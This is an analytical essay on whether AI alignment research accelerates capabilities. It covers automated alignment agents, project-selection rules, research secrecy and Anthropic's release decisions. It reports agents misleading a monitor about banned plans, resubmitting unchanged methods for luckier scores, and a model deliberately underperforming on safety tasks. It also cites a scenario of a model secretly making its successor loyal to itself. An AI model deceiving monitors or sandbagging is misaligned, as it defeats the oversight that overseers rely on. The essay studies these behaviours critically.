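In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents researched how to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days on four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between the two models. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) justifies the work on the grounds that there are far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them.

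According to The Decoder, the effect of the agents' winning method vanished when Anthropic tried it on its larger production models. The agents had found a very good way to raise one score on two small models, but nothing in that score indicated that the method would fail elsewhere.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made transfer a central part of their test. Working through Anthropic's fellows programme, they chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, and the agents followed the same procedure for each.

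1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and choose a method. They describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that they can't invent the reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
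4. The research agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. They then try again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

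A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of three gaps gives a mean of 0.43, while closing 0.9 of two gaps and none of the third gives zero.

The last column of the table shows how much larger the biggest model was on which the researchers tested the fix.

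| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when pressed | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% | 2× |
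| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Grabs advantages it doesn't need | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Adds claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

All ten fixes also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had no information about, and the gains persisted on the larger models. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and grades the answers. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. This is much stronger evidence than the April result, though the agents trained models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate run, agents reduced all ten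 failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

The agents mostly refined methods that people had published. For sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, the family of methods that grew out of RLHF.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and write it up. Their 30 ideas covered seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

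The agents had a large advantage because they could test an idea, see its score and try again, while the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average and people closed 20%, but this compares the agents' winning methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is indirect, and think it supports having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

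The difference in cost is more convincing. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the GPUs.

Chen and colleagues also gave the human ideas to new teams of agents as starting points. Over 30 runs, these teams did about as well as 30 others that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same literature, so this shows only that an extra human idea made no clear difference, not that human ideas are useless to agents.

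### A test on Claude

The plan needs AI systems that can align models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on an index of general capability (156 against 158). In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

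Anthropic calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it was trying to improve the same Petri score that the researchers used to judge it, and because Anthropic's normal training has to prevent far more than ten kinds of failure. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, so the test provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

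Even so, if a few days of automated work could replace even part of the usual alignment training, a company waiting to release a new model could do so sooner or use the saved compute for something else. This would speed up AI development directly, and the speedup would be greatest if the plan succeeds.

### What the study did not measure

Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes improved safety without degrading capabilities, but according to the appendix to the full report, scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. To save time, Chen and colleagues checked each model on only 700 questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They rejected a method only if a score dropped by too much to be chance, which usually meant more than 11 to 13 points.

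Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten cases probably reflect a real alignment tax. InstructGPT became popular by following instructions well, so users would notice a loss of this size. The fixes worked but probably made the models less useful, which counts against the inherence reading. The result also illustrates how selection would work here, since a company would presumably keep searching until it found a fix that customers didn't mind.

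The study did not test other abilities, such as programming, or whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents had no score to raise. Others appear only when a model works alone for days. Chen and colleagues fear that such failures will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, because a test that lasts days allows far fewer attempts than a 30-minute one.

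The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The cheating was easy to catch because these agents often wrote down what they were doing.

### Whether the skill can be kept to safety

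Little in this procedure is specific to safety. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with programming tests, the same agents would look for ways to improve the model's programming. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, but agents tested on MLE-bench work in much the same way. Anthropic has published its software so that others can align their own models, and a developer could adapt it to improve other scores.

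The experiments give better evidence that general research skill carries over to alignment than that alignment skill carries over to general research. Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose model, and it beat specialists' untested ideas when Chen and colleagues gave it instructions, tools and a score. In that sense, the safety team used an ability that Anthropic already had, and the experiment did little to improve that ability.

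Much of alignment research consists of writing training code, finding bugs and interpreting results. A model trained specifically to do alignment research would be more useful for any kind of AI research if it improved at these tasks. None of these experiments measured the size of this effect.

A model might also have the necessary research skills but not use them for safety. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that it had caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A developer with such a model could get faster capabilities research without the safety research meant to accompany it.

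If the skill is general, its effect on safety depends on how companies divide their computing power. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 for security reasons. It reported that within a week, the compute used for Astra-class models in the workloads it studied fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. The restrictions were not meant to shift resources to alignment, but the result shows how quickly researchers find other uses for spare compute. OpenAI's earlier promise of 20% suggests that a public commitment may not be enough to reserve compute for alignment.

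### A benchmark for companies to compete on

frmsaul proposes to use competition for safety by creating AISafetyResearchBench, a large benchmark of safety research tasks. Companies already have benchmarks for automated capabilities research, and data companies sell them tasks to train on. The safety equivalents are small and cover only parts of the field. A popular leaderboard might lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to race for the best safety research assistant. It could also tell researchers which tasks to delegate to which model, and help them notice a model that was holding back.

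The proposal is based on the argument that companies will automate capabilities research anyway, so safety research must keep pace. Anthropic gives the same reason for its experiments. frmsaul accepts that safety research can speed up capabilities, as RLHF did, but thinks one more benchmark would add little to the talent and money already going into capabilities.

This counterfactual argument is stronger than it was for RLHF. In 2017, few people outside the safety teams were trying to train advanced systems on human preferences, whereas automating AI research is now an explicit goal of OpenAI and the subject of several commercial benchmarks. But the argument's strength depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Practice at finding a hidden flaw in a model probably helps capabilities research less than practice at training small models or at reinforcement learning with rare rewards. frmsaul's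 list of suitable tasks includes all three. As with MLE-bench, companies could train on the general tasks and use the improved models for whatever research they liked.

### Questions without a score

The most detailed objection to the plan is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It argues that the plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and see whether it improved. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm in the real world, but they can't safely release it to find out. They have to rely on indirect evidence, which people may misjudge without noticing.

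It is also hard to combine evidence from several safety tests, because the tests may share errors. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing them all. But if all five rely on the same assumption, and there is a 2% chance that the assumption is wrong in a way that lets the model pass everything, its chance of passing them all is at least 1 in 50. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI to have more of these shared errors, because the agents are often copies of one model. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

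This contradicts the 2022 plan's assumption that alignment research is easy to check. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing failures that have benchmarks, and they present their results as evidence only about that kind of work. Someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right things. The April experiment also had a clear score, but its best method failed on Anthropic's own models.

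frmsaul agrees that people must still decide what to measure, and that some questions, such as whether a safety method will work on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score. The reply is that agents can do the measurable work and free researchers for the rest. This would help, but there is a limit to how much. If researchers spend 60% of their time on measurable tasks and agents take over all of them, the researchers can give the remaining questions 2.5 times as much attention (1 / 0.4). If measurable tasks take up 90% of capabilities research, the same change frees ten times as much attention for the rest of that work. These percentages are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues' claim that alignment has more tasks without clear scores implies a difference in this direction.

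The calculation also assumes that agents' work needs no checking. Bowkis and colleagues expect review to become harder as agents produce more research and more complicated arguments, so checking would take up some of the time that automation saves.

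## Choosing and withholding safety research

If some safety methods speed up AI development and others don't, researchers can try to work only on the ones that don't. They can also do whatever work seems best and withhold the results or the finished model. Safety researchers have tried both, and the outcomes test the choice reading.

### The safety-capabilities balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set out the best-known rule for choosing projects, which asks safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.) In their example, a researcher could raise a model's score on a safety test with a method that improves only that score, or with one that makes the model better at everything. They call the general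 improvement a capabilities externality. They regard its effect on safety as mixed, because a more intelligent model is better at avoiding accidents but also better at causing harm. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

Their main reason is that plenty of people already work on general capabilities, so a safety property that improves whenever models get smarter will improve without help from safety researchers. Safety researchers contribute only by making models safer than they would have been by default.

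Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike the training data. Image classifiers that do better on ImageNet, a standard test of accuracy, also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by training a better classifier. The usual score for a detector is the probability that it rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one. If the trend continued, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88%. The rule favours other methods, which improve detection without improving accuracy.

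Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how any new method affects both the safety goal and something that tracks general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. They also wrote a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs, follows a similar rule. According to its *AI Safety Research*, it does not pursue research that makes a model safer by making it more capable in general.

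### What passes and what fails

The table applies the rule to several kinds of research that Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss.

| Research | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Passes | It can improve while accuracy stays the same |
| Honesty and calibration | Passes | They concern how faithfully a model reports its beliefs and confidence, not how much it knows |
| Modelling lasting human values, such as friendship | Passes | Values say little about how to perform ordinary tasks |
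| AI advice for political leaders | Undecided | It is worth pursuing only if the capabilities externalities are avoidable |
| Truthfulness in general | Partly fails | It includes accuracy, which is a general capability |
| Training on users' preferences across many tasks | Fails | Users prefer smarter models |
| Better models of the world | Fails | They prevent accidents by making the system more capable |

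Training on users' preferences includes RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika published this verdict in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, so they had used the rule to identify the most important case in advance.

However, the measurements they recommend might have missed it. RLHF alone lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard benchmarks, so a researcher looking only at those scores could have concluded that it had no capabilities externality. The questionnaire is more likely to catch it because it lists helpfulness and following clear instructions among the general capabilities. Whether RLHF passes therefore depends on how broadly one defines capabilities. If the definition covers only benchmark performance, RLHF could pass and still make models much easier to sell.

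The third row of the table has held up less well. Hendrycks had earlier helped create ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, and the safetywashing study later found that its scores closely tracked capabilities. This suggests that larger models would have improved at moral judgement anyway, though it doesn't show that work on moral judgement speeds up AI. Measuring such things, as the rule itself advises, revealed the mistake, but only after two more years.

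CAIS's later work includes an "unlearning" method that follows the rule more clearly, removing knowledge useful for weapons while leaving a model's general abilities mostly intact. But CAIS also labels three of its projects as capability benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These projects comply with the wording of the rule because a benchmark doesn't improve any model directly. However, they can still give developers a target, which a rule about methods doesn't cover.

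### How much a small speed-up matters

In a January 2023 interview (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*), Sam Altman rejected the distinction behind the rule. He called capabilities and alignment research "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each has helped the other. RLHF is evidence for the second claim. But this doesn't mean that faster progress makes AI safer, because what matters is how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of ability. If very capable systems will understand that people don't want to be harmed, they will understand it whether they arrive in 2030 or 2035, and the earlier date would leave people less time to prepare.

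Some alignment researchers accept that a speed-up does harm but think the rule exaggerates how much. They would judge a project by its net benefit:

net benefit = *s* − *Xc*

Here *s* is the gain in safety, *c* is the amount by which the project speeds up AI, and *X* is the harm done by each unit of speed-up. Suppose two projects take the same work, and the first has *s* = 1 and *c* = 0 while the second has *s* = 10 and *c* = 1. The first has the better ratio of safety to capabilities, but the second has the greater net benefit whenever *X* is less than 9.

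These researchers also think *c* is usually small. One of them estimated that if safety researchers made up 10% of the field and completely ignored capabilities externalities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, or less than about five weeks over ten years. Even 10% more people working on capabilities might add only about 3%, since researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends heavily on computing power. But the estimate treats safety researchers as average contributors, and a few of their ideas, such as RLHF, had far more influence than average.

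Defenders of the rule reply that net benefit may be the right goal but a bad way to make decisions. A researcher has to guess all three quantities, often while working for a company that profits from the speed-up and wanting to believe the project is worthwhile. A simple rule against capabilities externalities is harder to bend. This argument applies well to a safety team inside an AI company, but less well to an independent researcher, who has less reason to underestimate *c* and may give up useful projects by following the rule.

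The two sides also disagree about commercial value. Critics of the rule expect any robustness method that works in practice to help sales, even if it adds nothing to a model's general abilities, because unreliable systems are unsuitable for many jobs. They expect the same of a method that stops chatbots from confidently stating falsehoods. Defenders answer that this effect is tiny compared with that of direct work on capabilities, and that the same reasoning would rule out discussing the risks of AI, which also attracts investors. The second argument is fair, but RLHF casts doubt on the first, because it probably affected the industry more by attracting customers than by adding new abilities.

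There is more agreement about whether safety researchers should build stronger models to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can work on the many neglected problems in existing models and wait for others to build the stronger ones. Some critics of the rule also lean towards waiting, because safety researchers can still make the easy discoveries about a stronger model after somebody else builds it. By this standard, building frontier models for safety research is harder to justify than RLHF was, because the speed-up is deliberate.

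### The case for a negative alignment tax

In 2024, another group of alignment researchers recommended nearly the opposite of the rule. They argued that the world will build more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so researchers should prioritize finding methods that reduce the danger and also give developers what they want. Such methods have a negative alignment tax. The group considered RLHF an early and imperfect example and thought there might be a great many others.

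The argument depends on adoption. Suppose method A would prevent half of all harmful behaviour in any model that used it, but makes the model slower, so developers use it in only 5% of models. Method B prevents only a tenth of harmful behaviour but improves the product, so developers use it in 90% of models. If the models are otherwise alike, A prevents 2.5% of harmful behaviour overall and B prevents 9%. The InstructGPT paper gives a similar reason for trying to keep RLHF's alignment tax low.

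One critic replied that the benefit of such methods to developers is itself the problem. RLHF trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, but it also makes the model more valuable. This encourages companies to build stronger models, which may do harm that people don't recognise in time. Someone can also use RLHF to make a more persuasive spambot, which is probably easier than using it to make a spambot detector.

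The group answered that without such techniques, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or build bombs. This is true of harmlessness training, but RLHF also trains models to be helpful, which is what made them answer such questions readily in the first place, as InstructGPT did when asked about shoplifting. A fair comparison would be with a base model, which is less likely to refuse but also much less useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

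Defenders of the safety-capabilities rule also reply that if robustness research became the best way to improve a model's accuracy, capabilities researchers would rush into it, and safety researchers could leave it to them. In general, the more profitable a safety method is, the more likely a company is to develop it anyway. This reduces both the harm and the benefit of a safety researcher working on it.

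Together, these arguments favour methods with an alignment tax close to zero. Developers can adopt such methods at little expense, but a company wouldn't have found them profitable enough to develop without a safety researcher's help. Hendrycks and Mazeika could accept this conclusion, since they also want researchers to make safety features cheaper so that future developers will include more of them.

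### A method with a small tax

*Alignment Pretraining* tests a method of roughly this kind. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. For another, the AI systems in the synthetic documents behaved badly.

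They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
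| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated about 2,800 examples of well-behaved AI for each scenario in the first column, so those results partly reflect what was in the training text. The second column is better evidence because the synthetic text did not cover its scenarios. The effect also persisted after all the models went through the same instruction and preference training. When the prompt then asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

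The method lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points. Adding the synthetic text only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can apply the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

A loss of four points would matter to a company that advertises gains of one or two, but the method clearly passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule. It is less clear how much safety the method provides. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence of a harmful tendency. A choice between two written options is also little evidence of how a much stronger model would behave during days of unsupervised work. The researchers did not test whether users would prefer the resulting model, so its commercial effect is unknown, but there is no obvious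 reason to expect one as large as RLHF's.

### Control and misuse

A method can pass the rule and still create a different danger. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write, describes how to find and strengthen the patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a quality such as honesty. According to the paper's x-risk sheet, the method nudges the behaviour of a fixed model and so does not broadly improve its capabilities. But *Misalignment or misuse?* cites it as an example of control that could help the wrong people, since someone who can make a model more honest can also make it more deceptive or power-seeking.

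The paper argues that catastrophic misuse requires the AI system's cooperation. A dictator who wants to use a very powerful AI to take over a country needs it to follow a plan through many steps. If the AI has goals of its own, the plan may fail, though the AI may then be dangerous for other reasons. Alignment techniques make the system predictable enough to use for good or bad purposes.

How much a technique adds to this risk depends on who can use it. Any user can try to jailbreak a chatbot. Retraining a model with RLHF requires at least permission to fine-tune it, and changing its internal representations requires access to its activations, which normally only the developer has. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with the skill and equipment can do all three. The developer's staff can too, and so can a government that coerces them.

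The paper doesn't claim that alignment must increase misuse. An AI aligned with the interests of everyone affected would refuse to help one group dominate the rest. But whoever controls the weights can use the same alignment techniques to give the AI different aims.

The paper's most promising candidates for "worst-case AI safety", which would avoid adding such control, are robustness and AI control. Robustness keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, and AI control tries to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The paper also recommends that alignment papers briefly assess how people might misuse the technique, and that safety tests cover misuse by developers and by people who steal a model's weights. It especially emphasises governance, because outside risk assessments and less intense competition could reduce the risks of takeover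 and misuse at the same time.

This programme would probably do more to limit misuse than to slow AI development. A company can offer a jailbreak-resistant model to more customers, and with good control methods it can use a model before fully trusting it. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to fund the research.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and that misuse of alignment techniques has already begun. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The country's internet regulator reportedly expects each company to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A developer can train a model to refuse these prompts the same way it trains one to refuse requests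 for bomb-making instructions.

Chinese companies also remove forbidden material from training data with keyword lists, and the state censored the internet long before chatbots existed. This censorship was therefore possible without alignment techniques, though they made it more precise. They may also have helped the Chinese AI industry grow, because a company that cannot make its chatbot follow the rules cannot sell it to the public. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They recommend competition between models with different outlooks, better audits, public education, and more thought from researchers about who might use their methods.

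### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had long worked on the mathematical foundations of safe AI and published much of what it found. In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless its staff specifically decided to release them.

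MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts for thinking about intelligent systems, a goal it called deconfusion. It worried that a real advance of this kind would help anyone build such systems, including people with no interest in safety. The policy of withholding results also helped the research, because staff could follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to publish, and they spent less time explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

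MIRI kept hiring under its secrecy policy, at least at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer. MIRI also continued to publish some of its older line of work, and a researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI arranged for his work to remain public by default.

However, outsiders could no longer judge most of the new research, and at least one regular donor declined to give that year because of this. People elsewhere also lost the chance to find the researchers' mistakes or build on their ideas. In late 2020, about two years after announcing the policy, MIRI said the research programme had largely failed and that it was moving on. Outsiders cannot tell whether criticism from other researchers would have saved the programme or ended it sooner.

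MIRI was in one respect a good candidate for secrecy, despite Ellul's view that others soon make the same discoveries. A discovery can stay secret for much longer when nobody else is looking for it, and *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a survey of the field for donors, describes MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce.

There is no sign that the policy slowed AI development, though. The research programme did not produce the insights MIRI wanted, so MIRI probably had little to withhold. The main advances of those two years, including GPT-3, came from training larger neural networks, which MIRI did not work on. MIRI may also have affected the pace of AI mostly in ways that withholding results could not prevent. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky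 had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating to make a point, but Yudkowsky's warnings had certainly reached people who went on to build AI.

### Conjecture and the interpretability debate

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its policy on hazardous information in July 2022, a few months after it opened. Two of its founders had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away, so the policy was a considerable change of approach for them. Its main purpose was to avoid speeding up the arrival of AGI. The policy sorted projects into public, private and secret ones, and employees could discuss a secret project only with colleagues on the list of people allowed to know about it.

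A policy of this kind has fewer drawbacks than MIRI's because it allows harmless work to be published. Conjecture published several interpretability results in 2022, including an early report on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into simpler parts. Other researchers took up the method, and in 2023 it became one of the most popular in the field. The remaining drawback, which is harder to see, is that employees who cannot discuss a project with colleagues will sometimes repeat work or miss an obvious objection.

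Conjecture has not said what it withheld, so outsiders cannot estimate the effect on the pace of AI. If any company withholds an idea that is later discovered elsewhere, its secrecy delayed the idea by no more than the time between the two discoveries. If the idea never appears, outsiders have nothing to measure. A company could make an estimate possible by recording its secret ideas with dates and publishing the list once others had rediscovered them.

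In the spring of 2023, interpretability researchers argued over whether the whole field should become more secretive. Architecture papers such as *Hungry Hungry Hippos* had recently cited interpretability research, which made the risk of speeding up AI development seem more concrete. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, supported the research but warned that successful work would show people how to build more powerful systems. He wanted researchers to be ready to stop publishing before that point.

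The AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. They proposed that researchers publish work widely if it would do little to advance capabilities, and show riskier findings first to a few people they trusted. Publishing helps newcomers learn the field and lets others catch errors, which matters a lot in a young science whose results are easy to misread. But a general finding about how neural networks work may help engineers improve models long before it helps anyone detect a deceptive one.

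Their proposal relies on researchers to decide which results to withhold, a hard judgement that they are poorly suited to make. Researchers often can't foresee what others will do with a result, and their careers depend on publishing. A trusted circle also has to include people who understand the work, and many of those people are employed by the companies whose progress the secrecy is supposed to slow.

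The debate produced no common policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academic groups continued to publish a great deal of interpretability research, and Goodfire later built a business on it. So far, this openness seems to have done little to speed up the development of the most capable models, which suggests that strict secrecy in 2023 would have harmed the field more than it helped. But Soares was warning about a later stage, when researchers understand models well enough to redesign them. The lack of a common policy will matter more if they reach that stage.

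### Claude's delayed release

Some opponents of the rule for choosing projects thought it was better to intervene later. They would let researchers do work that makes products viable, but object when a company launches a product in a way that attracts a lot of attention and money. Their example of good behaviour was Anthropic, which trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it.

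Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had withheld Claude to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and had chosen to use it for safety research first. It released Claude that month, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay lasted nearly a year, but ChatGPT was already available for the last three and a half months, so withholding Claude had less effect by then.

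The delay did little harm to the research, since Anthropic's own staff could study the model throughout, and they published *Constitutional AI* during this period. Outside researchers had to wait, but the commercial loss was larger. Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first famous chatbot, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money, and OpenAI's product became the one most people had heard of. Developers rarely accept a real loss for the sake of caution when no law or customer requires it, so this case counts somewhat against the selection reading. However, the delay did not last for years, and Anthropic ended it when the commercial reasons to release the model had become much stronger.

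The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka gives a rough idea of how much time the delay could have gained. If Anthropic had released Claude in mid-August 2022, and Claude had caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the excitement would have begun three and a half months earlier. Christiano thought ChatGPT had hastened the public's discovery of language models by at most the same amount. By the two men's estimates for ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint may have gained between one and sixteen weeks. It may have gained less, since the company was little known in 2022 and might not have attracted as many users.

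Some of that gain may have been lost, because even an unreleased model can put pressure on rivals who know, or guess, that it exists. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Claude helped to start the race earlier, but the article doesn't settle whether OpenAI would have started it a few weeks later anyway or another company might have started it a year later.

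Anthropic did not keep up this kind of restraint for long. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals, including GPT-4, on most of the common benchmarks. A company that sells models to pay for its safety research can hold one back for a while, but it needs customers, who compare its models with those of its competitors.

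## The 2026 dispute over alignment work at AI companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's strategy, which was to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and so make AI companies compete on safety. He wrote that this was no longer enough. He had become convinced that companies must also improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up.

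Some of Anthropic's researchers had gone further. Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the risk surged. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

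This was awkward for people who do alignment work at AI companies, because if their work doesn't lead to a plan for aligning much stronger models, its main effect might be to help the companies build those models sooner.

### The case against prosaic alignment

Most alignment work at AI companies is prosaic alignment, which applies ordinary machine-learning methods to present-day models. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, traces the term to a November 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. Christiano thought people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it. He concluded that researchers should start working on that case immediately.

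Yair Halberstadt, a software engineer who supports prosaic alignment, summarizes the case against it in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026). A company has to align a model before deploying it, so better alignment methods speed the company up. The methods probably won't work on superintelligence, so the extra speed brings no lasting safety. Well-behaved models also reduce the chance of a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable accident that might persuade people to pause AI research.

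Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between the abilities to develop stronger AI safely, to judge how risky it is, and to hold it back when necessary. In those terms, the critics think prosaic alignment improves the first ability a little and damages the other two.

Hubinger had already given the critics some support in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, the good behaviour that customers see in today's models is weak evidence about their successors.

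### Whether misbehaviour delays products

The claim that companies must align a model before they can deploy it can be checked against several cases in which models misbehaved in public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

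OpenAI therefore deployed a misbehaving model and withdrew it only after the fault became obvious. Withdrawing it was easy because the company could go back to the previous version. Not every customer objected to a flattering chatbot, either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

The table compares this case with some others from 2022 to 2025.

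| Product | Problem | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Early versions gave harmful and erratic answers | OpenAI spent six months making it safer and better aligned | Up to 6 months |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Historical errors, such as Nazi-era German soldiers of several races | Google switched off images of people but kept the chatbot running | About 6 months for that feature |
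| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, June 2024 | It needed to get better at refusing some content, and the servers weren't ready | OpenAI postponed the first small release | About 1 month |
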